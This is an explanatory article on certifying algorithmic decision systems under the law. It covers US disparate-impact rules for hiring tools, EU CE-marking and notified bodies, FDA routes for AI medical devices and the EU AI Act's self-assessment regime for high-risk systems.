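# Certifying that algorithms comply with the law, and the role of the algorithm inspector

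## What it means to certify that an algorithm obeys the law

Certifying that an algorithm obeys the law means that an independent body examines the software, checks it against a list of legal requirements, and issues a written statement that it meets them, usually valid for a fixed period. Regulators have long required similar certification for pacemakers and passenger lifts. Certifying software that makes decisions about people is new, and lawyers, engineers and regulators disagree about who should examine it and how much a certificate could prove.

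An automated decision system is software that makes or substantially shapes decisions about people, whether it follows fixed rules or applies a model trained on past data. The examples in the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum's *Auditing algorithms* (2022), a discussion paper from four UK regulators, include a mortgage decision and a camera system that estimates whether a supermarket customer is old enough to buy alcohol.

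An employer might receive 1,600 applications for a batch of similar jobs, score them all with a screening tool bought from a software company, and interview the 716 people above a cut-off. Strictly speaking, the software has rejected nobody, because a recruiter could still open any of the other 884 files. But if no recruiter does, the score alone has decided who gets an interview.

The words "substantially shapes" cover that situation, which the law has not always covered. Desmoulin-Canselier and Le Métayer (2018), in *Algorithmic Decision Systems in the Health and Justice Sectors*, pointed out that the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people special rights against decisions based "solely" on automated processing, while vendors in medicine and law market most of their products as decision support. They worried that this focus on full automation would leave decision aids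 unchecked. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed the gap in its 2023 SCHUFA judgment, about a German credit-scoring agency, when it held that producing a score already counts as an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it.

### Three kinds of legal duty

Some duties concern outcomes. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main US statute against job discrimination, forbids an employer to turn someone down because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. It also forbids some practices that were not designed to exclude anyone. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), an employer required a high-school education or a pass in a general intelligence test. Neither requirement was significantly related to job performance, and both disqualified Black applicants at a higher rate. The Supreme Court ruled against the employer, although the lower courts had found no intent to discriminate.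 Lawyers call this kind of liability disparate impact. Charlotte Burrows, a former chair of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, reduces it to one question about any screening device, old or new: "does it actually measure what the job requires?" She applies the question to AI screeners in particular in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (2026).

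Other duties are procedural: telling people that software is assessing them, giving reasons, and letting a human review the result. For example, when the GDPR allows a fully automated decision because a person has consented to it, that person still has the right to obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. Almost none of this depends on the scoring code. Even if a software company builds a flawless tool, an employer can still break the law by never telling applicants about it or by giving nobody the authority to reverse a score.

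The organisations behind the system also have duties to manage risk and keep records. Desmoulin-Canselier and Le Métayer explain that a company selling a medical device in the EU, including diagnostic software, must set up, document and maintain a risk management system. In the US, federal guidelines call on employers to keep records that show how their selection procedures affect each sex and each racial and ethnic group. If an employer has no such data and employs few people from a group relative to the labour market, the enforcement agencies may infer from the missing records that the selection process has an adverse impact.

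An examiner needs different evidence for each kind of duty. They need data on real applicants to check outcomes, observations of how the employer's staff behave to check procedure, and files to check risk management and record-keeping. A single certificate of "compliance" for the hiring tool would require all of this evidence, and the software company has only part of it.

### Audit, inspection, certification and related terms

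Writers on algorithms use the vocabulary of checking loosely. These are the meanings that keep the proposals apart:

| Term | Meaning | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| Audit | A structured examination of a system or organisation against stated criteria, by insiders or outsiders | An accounting firm checks a company's annual accounts |
| Inspection | An examination under public legal powers, whether or not the examined party consents | A food safety officer walks into a restaurant kitchen |
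| Certification | A written statement by an independent body that something meets stated requirements | The US Green Building Council gives an office block its LEED rating for environmental design |
| Conformity assessment | The procedure that shows a product meets legal requirements before sale, by the maker or an outside body | A toy company tests a doll and puts the CE mark on it before selling it in the EU |
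| Accreditation | Formal recognition that an auditor or certifier is competent and independent | A national body vets the firm that certifies farms as organic |

Checks also differ in the examiner's relation to the sale. A farmer who checks her own spraying records is doing a first-party check. If the supermarket that buys her carrots sends staff to look at the fields, that is a second-party check. An organic certifier, who has no stake in the sale, does a third-party check. For the hiring tool, the corresponding examiners are the software company, the employer considering buying it, and an outside audit firm. A public inspector is also an outsider, but can inspect without being invited.

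The term that causes the most trouble is "audit". The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum used it for any assessment of an algorithmic system, from reading governance documents to testing outputs to examining the inner workings, by an in-house team, a hired firm or a regulator. In *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems*, Lam, Davidovic and colleagues (2024) propose a much narrower meaning, modeled on financial auditing. They are affiliated with BABL AI, a company that performs such audits. Their "criterion audit" is an independent external evaluation of whether a system meets the requirements of a particular law or standard. Each criterion must be a condition that an auditor can verify or observe, and definite enough for an unambiguous opinion. The system either passes or fails, whereas an impact assessment produces an open-ended list of risks in order of priority.

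Certification requires the narrower meaning, because other people can rely on a pass only if they know what the system passed. The auditors, companies and academics consulted by the UK regulators said much the same, and the regulators concluded that an audit without commonly agreed standards "cannot provide assurance, only advice". They also found that, outside highly regulated sectors such as health and aviation, anyone could enter the market for algorithm audits without any check on quality. In other industries, accreditation provides that check.

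Desmoulin-Canselier and Le Métayer describe certification as a process in which the public delegates the checking of certain criteria to an authority it trusts. They contrast it with explanation, which lets the people concerned understand a result for themselves, and argue that the law should require both. Even a good certificate for the hiring tool would not show a woman who had been screened out why her score was low.

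### The hiring tool in numbers

Suppose 1,000 of the 1,600 applicants are men and 600 are women. The tool selects 500 men, or 50%, and 216 women, or 36%. A group's impact ratio is its selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. For women, it is 0.36 / 0.50 = 0.72.

The usual American threshold for that figure is 0.80. It comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which the EEOC, the Justice Department, the Labor Department and the Civil Service Commission adopted together in 1978. Under the codified text (EEOC, 2024), federal enforcement agencies will "generally" regard a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact, and will generally not regard a higher rate that way. To reach 0.80, the tool would have had to select 240 women, 24 more than it did.

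The word "generally" matters because the Guidelines allow exceptions in both directions, several of which depend on sample size. If the tool had the same underlying selection rate for both sexes, chance alone would typically produce a gap of about 2.6 percentage points (the standard error) in a pool of this size. The actual gap is 14 points, about five and a half times as large, so chance is a very unlikely explanation. If the pool instead had 50 men, of whom the tool selected 25, and 25 women, of whom it selected 9, the ratio would still be 0.72. But the standard error would be about 12 points, so a 14-point gap would be unremarkable, and the agencies might decline to treat it as adverse impact. Conversely, if the tool had selected 255 of the 600 women in the original pool, the ratio would be 0.85, above the four-fifths threshold. Yet the gap would be almost three standard errors, and the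 agencies could still count it as adverse impact if they also judged it significant in practical terms.

Context can also override the number. An employer that has recruited hard among women may attract an unusual pool of applicants, and the agencies can take that into account. They also look first at the whole selection process. If later interviews offset the screening tool's effect, so that the final hires show no adverse impact, the agencies will not usually examine the tool by itself.

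The ratio of 0.72 is good evidence that this tool selects women at a markedly lower rate than men. It doesn't show that the tool is unlawful, because it bears on only the first of three steps in a disparate-impact claim under Title VII. First, the complainant must show that a particular practice causes the disparity. The employer can then answer that the practice is job related and consistent with business necessity. If that answer succeeds, the complainant can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an equally effective alternative with less impact. For a forklift-driving job, the employer has a strong answer if the tool gives points for forklift experience, but points for having played in a football team would be hard to defend.

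A ratio of 0.95 would not prove compliance either. The Guidelines do not cover age or disability discrimination, and selection rates do not show whether the employer told applicants about the software or gave them a way to challenge it.

There is now an open dispute in the US government over how much an employer must prove once the ratio looks bad. Under the Guidelines, a procedure with adverse impact counts as discrimination unless the employer has validated it, normally with a study showing, for example, that scores predict job performance. In June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel rejected that approach in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026). It argued that the approach pushes employers to make decisions by race in order to reach acceptable numbers, and it counted 34 "essential" documentation requirements for one type of validation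 study alone. On its reading, selection procedures are presumed to be job related, and only irrational or arbitrary ones can create liability. According to Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance*, former leaders of the EEOC replied that the Supreme Court has long enforced disparate impact without finding a constitutional conflict, and that the opinion relies on a concurrence by Justice Scalia that no other justice joined. An employer whose hiring tool has the same 0.72 ratio and no validation study has broken the law under the Guidelines, but probably not under the opinion.

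The four-fifths guideline may be rescinded. The federal personnel office (OPM) removed the Guidelines from its own hiring regulations in July 2026, though it still requires federal selection practices to be job related. By October the EEOC had sent its proposed rescission to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The National Law Review reported that the government's regulatory agenda projected a final rule in November 2026, which would take effect in January 2027 and let other agencies keep applying the Guidelines. The EEOC had earlier taken down a 2023 document that encouraged employers to test AI tools for adverse impact, according to Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026).

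None of this repeals Title VII, whose text has set out the disparate-impact claim since 1991, and the Justice Department's opinion does not bind the courts. But it shows why hiring software is difficult to certify. A certificate that the tool scores above 0.80 would show that it met an enforcement agency's rule of thumb on the day of the test, and the agency can withdraw that rule without any change to the statute.

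### Five views

There are five main proposals for showing that a system like this one is lawful. The first is to certify it like a product. The maker shows before sale, alone or with an outside body, that the system meets its legal requirements, and public authorities check the market afterwards. Supporters of a public algorithm inspector would give an official the legal power to demand access to any such system and report whether it obeys the law. Others would rely on private auditors, who examine systems against published criteria and issue certificates that buyers, insurers and regulators can use. Some computer scientists would require a mathematical proof that the system has a precisely defined property, such as an impact ratio above a fixed threshold, so that nobody has to trust an examiner. Sceptics think legality depends on context and judgement that no one can settle in advance, so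 they would rely on complaints, courts and continuing supervision instead of certificates.

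## How regulated products are certified today

Existing product certification offers two models for certifying algorithms. In the EU, most manufacturers check their own goods, or hire an approved outside firm to check them, and then declare that the goods comply with the law. For medical devices, the US gives the decision to a public agency, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA).

### From legal requirement to CE mark

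EU rules for electric kettles follow a template from 2008. Ashton (2026), in *European product act*, a briefing for the European Parliament, describes it as a set of reference provisions for laws on particular types of product. The template also covers toys, gas appliances, medical equipment and drones, and the EU AI Act uses it for high-risk systems. The usual reference work is the European Commission's *The ‘Blue Guide’ on the implementation of EU product rules 2022* (2022). It is not legally binding, but ICAEW (2022), an accountants' institute, calls it key to interpreting the rules.

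The law states only essential requirements, meaning results that the product must achieve. For example, a kettle must not give people electric shocks or get hot enough to endanger them, but the law doesn't specify how thick the insulation has to be. European legislators used to write that sort of detail into the law, and they needed unanimous agreement, so new rules took years to pass. In 1985 they decided to leave the detail to standards bodies.

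Three organisations, CEN, CENELEC and ETSI, write European standards, mainly through committees of experts from industry. A standard becomes a harmonised standard when the Commission requests it and then publishes its reference in the EU's Official Journal. A kettle that meets a harmonised standard has a presumption of conformity, which means that authorities must treat it as meeting the legal requirements that the standard covers, unless they can show otherwise. The manufacturer may ignore the standard, but must then show in another way that the kettle is safe. A toy maker can assess its own toy only if harmonised standards cover all the relevant requirements and it applies them. Otherwise it must send the toy to an outside body.

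The Commission says standards take an average of six years to write, and in October 2026 it proposed changes that it expects to cut this to four, according to EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026). The changes include firmer deadlines and interim documents that companies could use until the full standard is ready. CEN and CENELEC reject a higher figure of eight years, which came up in the European Parliament in March 2026, and argue that faster work also depends on the Commission. If no standard arrives, some product laws let the Commission write "common specifications" instead. Ashton reports that under a political deal from June 2026, the Commission could do this without first asking the standards bodies only as a last resort, and the power would lapse after 48 months.

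People also disagree about what standards committees should be allowed to decide. ANEC, which represents consumers in standardisation, wants to replace the present system with a permanent mechanism inside the Commission that could assess standards against fundamental rights. BusinessEurope, an employers' federation, wants an early check on draft laws so that legislators don't pass political questions to technical committees. Many more people would object to a committee of engineers deciding how large a gap in selection rates between men and women a hiring tool may produce than to one deciding how hot a kettle's handle may get.

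Once it has the standard, the company compiles a technical file containing the design drawings, a risk analysis, a list of the standards it applied and its test results. It then carries out the conformity assessment. The 2008 template sets out several procedures for this, called modules, and the law on each type of product specifies which ones a manufacturer can use. For a kettle, the module is internal control, so the company does the whole assessment itself, but for a passenger lift, an outside body has to take part.

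Finally, the company signs a declaration of conformity, which makes it legally responsible for the claim, and puts the CE mark on the kettle. The mark on a kettle means only that the manufacturer has declared that the product complies, though shoppers often think a public authority has approved it.

### Notified bodies, accreditation and market checks

The outside assessors, called notified bodies, are mostly private testing or certification companies. A manufacturer can choose any notified body in the EU that covers its type of product, and pays it for the work. This arrangement drew heavy criticism after the PIP breast implant fraud.

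A company that wants to become a notified body usually gets accredited first. Each EU country has a single national accreditation body, such as DAkkS in Germany, which examines the company's staff, methods and independence. Accreditation bodies may not make a profit or compete with one another, and their counterparts in other countries review their work. Ashton describes accreditation as control "in the public domain and not as a commercial activity". A government authority then designates the company for particular products and procedures and notifies the Commission and the other member states, which can object. The process is stricter for medical devices, where experts from the Commission and other countries assess the applicant with the national authority.

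The kettle needs none of this because an outside assessment would add cost and delay but little safety. Engineers know the hazards well, and the company can run the tests set out in the standard itself. If the kettle hurts someone, the company is liable. EU law applies the same reasoning to medical devices, so companies that make wheelchairs or ordinary bandages can declare conformity themselves, but a pacemaker manufacturer can't.

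Self-declaration depends on market surveillance authorities to catch false declarations. They can demand the technical file, test samples and order recalls, but they check few products. Ashton reports 102 products checked per million inhabitants in 2024, up from 82 the year before. In a union of about 450 million people, that is roughly 46,000 products a year. Customs checks fell from 203 per million imports in 2022 to 82 in 2024, because the number of small parcels grew so fast.

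In spring 2025, officials looked at toys and small electronic devices on four large online marketplaces. They found that 55% broke the rules in some way, and laboratory tests found 84% to be dangerous. The officials targeted imports they considered especially likely to break the rules, so these figures don't represent products in general. Together with the low rate of checks, though, they suggest that a seller who ignores EU product law has a good chance of not being caught.

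### Approval by a public agency

The FDA's main advantage is its power to act before a product is first sold. The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024), which looks mostly at drugs, describes approval before sale as potentially the most powerful stage at which to regulate, because companies then have the strongest incentive to comply. Once a product is on the market, the agency's ability to act drops significantly. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023) adds that the developer bears the burden of proof and has to test the product under a protocol agreed with the FDA.

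The FDA sorts medical devices into three classes by risk, and most devices get a lighter review than its strictest one. Most class I devices, such as tongue depressors, need no review before sale. Class III devices, such as pacemakers, generally need premarket approval. To get it, the company has to show, usually with clinical trials, that there is reasonable assurance that the device is safe and effective.

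Class II devices usually go through the 510(k) route, named after a section of the federal statute. The company compares its device with a "predicate", a similar device already legally on the market, and the FDA decides whether the two are substantially equivalent. They must have the same intended use. If their technological characteristics differ, the differences must not raise different questions of safety and effectiveness, and the company must supply data showing that the new device is as safe and effective as the predicate. If the FDA finds the two substantially equivalent, it "clears" the new device.

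The De Novo route is for new devices that have no predicate but don't seem risky enough for class III. The FDA examines the device on its own evidence, creates a new category for it, and usually attaches "special controls", which are requirements that every later device in the category must also meet. The new device can then serve as a predicate for its competitors.

The table gives the standard fees for the US fiscal year that ended in September 2026 and the FDA's target times, which exclude days waiting for the company to answer questions. The last column comes from IntuitionLabs, a consultancy that tabulated the FDA's list of AI-enabled devices as it stood on September 5, 2026.

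| Route | What the company must show | Standard fee | Target time | AI-enabled devices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 510(k) | Substantial equivalence to a device already on the market | About $26,000 | 90 days | 1,553 |
| De Novo | Safety and effectiveness of a new type of low- or moderate-risk device | About $174,000 | 150 days | 40 |
| Premarket approval | Safety and effectiveness of a high-risk device | About $579,000 | 180 days, or 320 with an advisory panel | 21 |

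Of the 1,614 devices on the FDA's list, 96.2% came through 510(k). A study of the 1,430 devices authorised by the end of 2025 found the same share, according to AuntMinnie's *Radiology dominates thirty years of FDA AI device approvals*. The true number of devices is probably higher. The FDA has said the list is not comprehensive, and it adds a device only after publishing a summary of its decision.

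The FDA has therefore compared nearly all of these products with an older product and has rarely assessed whether one is safe and effective independently of such a comparison. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the US Supreme Court noted that the agency spent an average of 20 hours on a 510(k) review, compared with 1,200 hours on a premarket approval. Reviews have become more demanding since then, but a device can still be cleared as equivalent to a predicate that was itself cleared by comparison with an earlier one. After several such steps, the newest device may have little in common with the first.

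The evidence behind AI medical devices is often thin. RAPS (2025), a society for regulatory professionals, reported on a study of 903 devices in which almost a quarter of the submissions stated that the company had done no clinical performance study. In a separate review of 691 cleared devices, cited by IntuitionLabs, only 1.6% referred to data from randomised trials. The lack of randomised trials isn't always a problem. Running software on old scans that doctors have already diagnosed may be enough to show whether it can spot a brain bleed. But this can't show whether patients do better when their hospital uses the software.

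### One diagnostic tool in both systems

LumineticsCore, formerly called IDx-DR, was the first autonomous AI diagnostic system that the FDA authorised. Diabetes can damage the retina and eventually cause blindness, and many people with diabetes skip the eye examinations that would catch the damage early. The software analyses photographs of the retina taken at an ordinary doctor's office. Without a specialist having to review the photographs first, it reports that the patient should either see an eye specialist or be tested again in 12 months.

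No device on the market made this diagnosis without a specialist, so the company had no suitable predicate and applied to the FDA through the De Novo route. The FDA placed the software in class II and authorised it in April 2018, about three months after the request.

The main evidence was a trial of 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care sites, 819 of whom had all the data needed for the analysis. An independent reading centre graded more detailed images of the same eyes, and the researchers treated its grades as correct. By those grades, 198 people had more than mild disease, and the software caught 173 of them, a sensitivity of 87.4%. It correctly cleared 556 of the other 621, a specificity of 89.5%. The targets, set in advance, were 85% for sensitivity and 82.5% for specificity.

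The software beat both targets, the first only narrowly. With only 198 sick patients in the sample, the true sensitivity could plausibly be from about 82% to 91%. Still, anyone can look up these figures and decide whether missing one case in eight is acceptable for a screening test.

Competitors could then use the easier 510(k) route, and in 2020 the FDA cleared a rival product, EyeArt, with IDx-DR as its predicate. EyeArt's maker still needed clinical data because the special controls for this category require it. At 2026 rates, a company in the same position would save about $148,000 in fees, but a clinical trial on this scale would cost far more than the fee under either route.

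In the EU, the company would begin by working out its class under the Medical Device Regulation of 2017. Software that informs diagnosis is normally in class IIa. It moves up to class IIb if a wrong decision could cause a serious deterioration in someone's health, and to class III if the deterioration could be irreversible. A missed case of retinopathy can end in blindness, but a patient who gets tested every year has other chances to be diagnosed, so the company and its notified body could reasonably argue about the class. In all three classes, the company needs a notified body. It sold an earlier version in Europe, under the older and looser device directives, years before the FDA's decision. BSI's *Updated guidance on implementation of EU product rules* points out that the newer regulations put more emphasis on software and on the competence of notified bodies. (BSI is the British standards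 organisation, and its Dutch arm is itself a notified body.)

The notified body would audit the company's quality management system and review the technical file, including an evaluation of the clinical data. No EU rule sets a minimum sensitivity for retinal software, and a class IIa device would not automatically need a new trial, so the notified body would have to judge whether the existing data were good enough. If satisfied, it would issue a certificate for up to five years and return for an audit at least once a year. The company would then sign its declaration and apply the CE mark.

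This process commonly takes more than a year, and the notified body usually charges tens of thousands of euros. The EU route is therefore slower than the FDA's target for a De Novo request, but its fees are probably lower. It is also less open, because the FDA publishes a summary of the evidence behind its decision. The technical file and the notified body's assessment of a class IIa device normally stay confidential, so an outsider would have to trust the certificate without seeing the evidence for it.

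### What both systems assume

Although they differ, both systems rely on a defined product, a stated purpose for it, a measurable hazard, and a test that others can repeat.

LumineticsCore fits these conditions well. The FDA authorised a particular version of the software for use with a particular camera, in adults aged 22 or over who have diabetes and no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy. The main hazard is a missed case, which researchers can count. Another team could run the software on new patients, send the images to another reading centre and compare the results. Radiology accounts for about three-quarters of the 903 AI devices in the study that RAPS reported, perhaps partly because a scan doesn't change between one reading and the next.

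FDA-style review is poorly suited to systems with open-ended uses. The Ada Lovelace Institute notes that the FDA mostly assesses safety and efficacy in narrow contexts. AI Now argues that FDA-style review works best on a specific application, because nobody can list in advance all the harms that a general-purpose model might cause. As of September 2026, the FDA had not authorised any device that uses generative AI, according to The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices*.

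A hiring tool is somewhere in between. Its purpose is fairly narrow, but the software company supplies only part of the decision process, since each employer chooses the cut-off score and which jobs to use the tool for. An examiner can measure the gap in selection rates between groups, but whether the gap is lawful depends on the job. Checking whether the scores are accurate is harder still, because nobody knows how well the rejected applicants would have done the job, whereas a reading centre can determine which patients were ill.

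## The case for certifying algorithms like products: the EU AI Act

The EU has put hiring tools under product law despite these difficulties. Its AI Act, adopted in 2024, treats recruitment software as high-risk, along with software that scores borrowers, marks exams or assesses welfare claims. A company that wants to sell such a system in the EU will have to carry out a conformity assessment, sign a declaration and apply the CE mark. The Act calls this company the "provider" and the employer that uses the tool the "deployer".

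The rules for hiring tools were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In July 2026 the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027, so nobody has yet seen how well the procedure works for hiring.

### Why reuse product law

If a woman whom the tool has screened out can show facts that suggest discrimination, EU discrimination law requires the employer to prove that there was none. But those facts are hard to get, because she sees only her own rejection. Galina Meister, an engineer born in Russia, applied twice for a software job at a German company in 2006, and the company rejected her both times without an interview. In 2012 the EU's Court of Justice held that she had no right to find out whether the company had hired someone else, although a court could take into account the company's refusal to tell her.

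Product law puts the burden of demonstrating compliance on the provider before anyone applies for a job. The provider can't lawfully sell a hiring tool until it has written technical documentation showing that the tool complies. It also has the training data and can retrain the model, so it can correct faults. If it sells the same tool to 300 employers, correcting a fault before the first sale protects applicants to all of them, whereas a successful lawsuit might change the practice of only one.

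One set of rules also covers the whole EU market. A provider that has completed the procedure can sell its tool in all 27 member states, and none of them can require a second assessment against the same requirements. Under the text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law applies to providers that put AI systems on the EU market even if they are established outside it.

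Finally, the EU doesn't have to build an inspectorate from nothing, because accreditation bodies, notified bodies and market surveillance authorities already exist. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act and postponed its rules, lets notified bodies for medical devices or lifts assess the AI inside those products without a separate designation under the Act. This applies for 18 months from 27 July 2026, and only if the body's national authority has already checked its independence and competence against parts of the Act.

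This last advantage is much greater for lifts than for hiring. Testing companies have decades of experience with brakes and electrical insulation, but very little with job discrimination.

### Who does the assessment

Article 43 of the Act determines who assesses a high-risk system. (The online text in the European Commission's *Article 43* doesn't yet include the 2026 changes, which affect the last row of this table.)

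| Type of system | Procedure | Who checks before sale |
|---|---|---|
| Systems for recruitment, education, credit, welfare, critical infrastructure, policing, migration or the courts | Internal control (Annex VI) | The provider |
| Biometric systems that identify people at a distance, sort them into categories or infer their emotions | Internal control if the provider has applied harmonised standards, otherwise outside assessment (Annex VII) | The provider or a notified body |
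| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices and lifts | The existing procedure for the product, with the Act's requirements added | Whoever the product's own law requires |

The law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control* reproduces Annex VI. Under this procedure, the provider verifies that its quality management system complies with the Act and examines its own technical documentation to decide whether the AI system meets the requirements. It also verifies that its design process and its plan for monitoring the system after sale match the documentation.

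According to the European Commission's *Annex VII*, a notified body examines the quality management system and the technical documentation, and keeps the quality management system under surveillance afterwards. It can also ask for the training data, and can run its own tests if the provider's don't satisfy it. As a last resort, it can demand access to the trained model. If the system passes, the notified body issues a certificate, which lasts up to four years for a biometric system.

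For biometric systems, as for toys, self-assessment depends on harmonised standards. Legislators did not attach this condition to hiring tools. Under Article 43, providers of these tools "shall" use internal control, so they must assess their own tools even when no standard exists.

When police, immigration or asylum authorities plan to use a biometric system that needs outside assessment, a market surveillance authority takes the place of the notified body. A public authority therefore reviews the system before anyone uses it, much as the FDA reviews a medical device.

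Some regulated products contain AI, such as a lift whose doors use an AI camera to avoid closing on passengers. Lifts already need assessment by a notified body, which would now also check the camera software against the AI Act. The notified body would have to apply for designation under the Act by 28 January 2028. Machinery no longer follows this route, because the 2026 amendment moved it out of the Act's main requirements. The Commission has to write equivalent rules into machinery law by August 2028.

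The amended Article 43 is less clear about products that manufacturers may assess themselves if they follow harmonised standards. One sentence lets manufacturers keep that option only if they have also applied standards or common specifications covering all the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Under the next two sentences, adding AI to a product does not change the manufacturer's choice of procedure. If the AI standards are still missing when the rules begin to apply, manufacturers and authorities could reasonably disagree about which provision prevails.

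### The hiring tool, document by document

The software company first has to decide whether its tool is high-risk. The Act exempts some systems that do only narrow or preparatory tasks, such as converting CVs to a common format. A company that relies on this exemption has to write down its reasons and register the system, but doesn't need anyone's permission. The exemption never covers a system that profiles people. Scoring applicants on their work history and skills is profiling, so a tool that does this is high-risk.

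The company then prepares a risk management file, which lists the foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights and describes what the company has done to reduce them. It must also test the tool against measures and thresholds set in advance, and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Suppose it tests the tool on 1,600 past applications and gets the same impact ratio for women as before, 0.72. The Act contains no minimum ratio, and the American four-fifths guideline has no force in the EU. The tool would therefore pass if the company had set its threshold at 0.70, but fail at 0.80. The company would have to justify its choice in the file, but nobody with the power to reject that justification has to read it before the tool is sold.

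A second set of records covers data. The training and test data must be relevant and sufficiently representative, and the company has to look for biases that could lead to discrimination. It can check for bias between men and women using ordinary personal data. Data on ethnicity, religion or health has special protection under EU law, so the company may process it only where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. It must also show that other data, such as synthetic or anonymised data, would not be good enough. It has to delete the protected data once it has corrected the bias.

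These records go into the technical documentation, together with a description of the tool's purpose, its design choices and its test results. Under the amendment, small and medium-sized enterprises and "small mid-caps", which have fewer than 750 employees, can use a simplified form that the Commission still has to draw up. Many companies that sell hiring software would qualify.

The instructions for use are the main document the employer sees. They must state how accurate the tool is, how it performs for particular groups where relevant, and how a person can oversee it. For this tool, useful instructions would explain how a recruiter can open the files of applicants below the cut-off and reverse a low score.

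The company also needs a quality management system, with written procedures for matters such as design, testing, data and complaints. The company then carries out the three checks in Annex VI, signs the EU declaration of conformity, applies the CE mark, which for software can be digital, and registers the tool in a public EU database. An applicant can look up what the tool is for and read the declaration and instructions, but the full technical documentation and test reports stay with the company.

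Nobody outside the company has to read the technical file or run the software before the first sale. The 2026 amendment lists codes for the kinds of AI system that a notified body can apply to assess. There are codes for AI in toys, lifts and medical devices and for the three types of biometric system, but none for recruitment, which confirms that no notified body could carry out these checks under the Act. A company that wants an independent opinion can hire a private auditor, but it still has to sign the declaration itself.

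A provider that makes a false declaration can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover. But even a truthful declaration would cover only EU product requirements, so an employer could still break discrimination or data protection law by using the tool. The AI Act also requires the employer to tell applicants that it is using the tool and to assign competent people to oversee it, but no one checks this before the first use either.

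### The state of the rules in December 2026

In July 2026, the European Union moved the AI Act's compliance date to 2 December 2027 for hiring tools and the other uses listed in the Act, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Legislators gave late standards and slow preparation by member states as the main reasons for the delay.

A tool that reaches the market before December 2027 has to meet the requirements only if its design changes significantly after that date. A company could start selling a hiring tool in November 2027 and continue for years without a conformity assessment, as long as it made no significant changes to the design. Few software companies leave a product unchanged for long, so this exemption probably matters less for hiring tools than for equipment with AI built into it. Systems intended for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030 even if their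 design hasn't changed.

The standards have taken longer than planned. In May 2023, the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC to deliver them by April 2025. According to *AI Act* (2025), a European Parliament research briefing updated in October 2026, the two bodies missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025. Slides in a Council of the EU working document give the second deadline as August 2026, but most of the standards were unfinished by then too.

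In October 2025 the standards bodies adopted an emergency measure to save time. Normally, national members comment on a draft during a public enquiry and later hold a formal vote on the final text. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains that they can now skip the formal vote if the enquiry goes well. Comments from the enquiry then have to wait for the next version of the standard, so a mistake that a company or consumer group finds in the draft may be published uncorrected.

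EN 18286, on quality management, was the first standard to support the Act. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as a standard for organisations that provide AI systems in any sector. CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, and the Commission published its reference in the Official Journal on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. Since then, a provider that follows the standard has had a presumption of conformity for the duties it covers. However, the standard concerns how a company organises its work, so a provider could follow all of it and still sell a tool with an impact ratio of 0.72.

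The standards that matter more for the tool itself are unfinished. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's standards office, listed the standards on bias, datasets, human oversight and risk management as in development in July 2026. The Parliament's briefing found that all the requested standards except EN 18286 were still in development in October. The draft on risk management was open for comment in Germany until 11 November, according to DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026).

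EN 18286 took about a year from the start of its public enquiry to reach the Official Journal. At the same pace, the risk management standard would be ready around September 2027, roughly three months before providers of hiring tools have to comply. A company can't wait that long to begin its risk management file, so it will have to work from drafts and hope that the final text is similar.

Outsiders also find it hard to follow how the committees reach their decisions. In November 2026 the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, called on the Commission to make the development of the standards more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

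Member states have been able to designate notified bodies under the Act since August 2025. The number designated so far is uncertain, but legislators cited delays in setting up national conformity assessment frameworks as one reason for amending the Act. A shortage would affect biometric systems first. If the rules for these systems applied today, every provider would need a notified body, because the necessary harmonised standards don't exist.

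### The dispute over self-assessment

Supporters of self-assessment point first to cost. In its 2021 impact assessment, the Commission estimated that compliance would cost €6,000 to €7,000 for an average high-risk system worth about €170,000, and verification another €3,000 to €7,500, in total 5% to 9% of the system's value. *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027* (Mills, 2026) attributes a much higher estimate to the Commission: €23,850 to €40,400 per system for certain high-risk systems. The two ranges probably count different things. A company without a quality management system would also have to set one up, which the study behind the impact assessment estimated would cost €193,000 to €330,000.

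Most of this money goes on testing, documentation and staff, which the company has to pay for no matter who does the assessment, so self-assessment mainly saves the outside assessor's fee. For a company with 300 customers, an extra €7,500 would come to €25 per customer. Cost alone is therefore a weak reason to let a widely used hiring tool skip outside assessment, though it is a better reason for a start-up with three customers.

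Delay is a more serious problem. A notified body commonly takes more than a year to certify a medical device, while a software company may release a new version of its hiring tool every month. The EU's 2017 medical device reform required existing devices to be recertified, but there were too few notified bodies to do this in time. In 2023 legislators extended the deadlines to 2027 and 2028 because they feared that hospitals would run short of devices.

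The assessors may also lack the right skills. According to the Act's recitals, which explain its rules, professional certifiers are experienced in product safety, and the risks here are different. Legislators therefore limited outside assessment "at least in an initial phase". An engineer who can tell whether a lift's brakes are safe has no particular qualification to judge whether an employer needs to require five years' unbroken experience, which may exclude more women than men.

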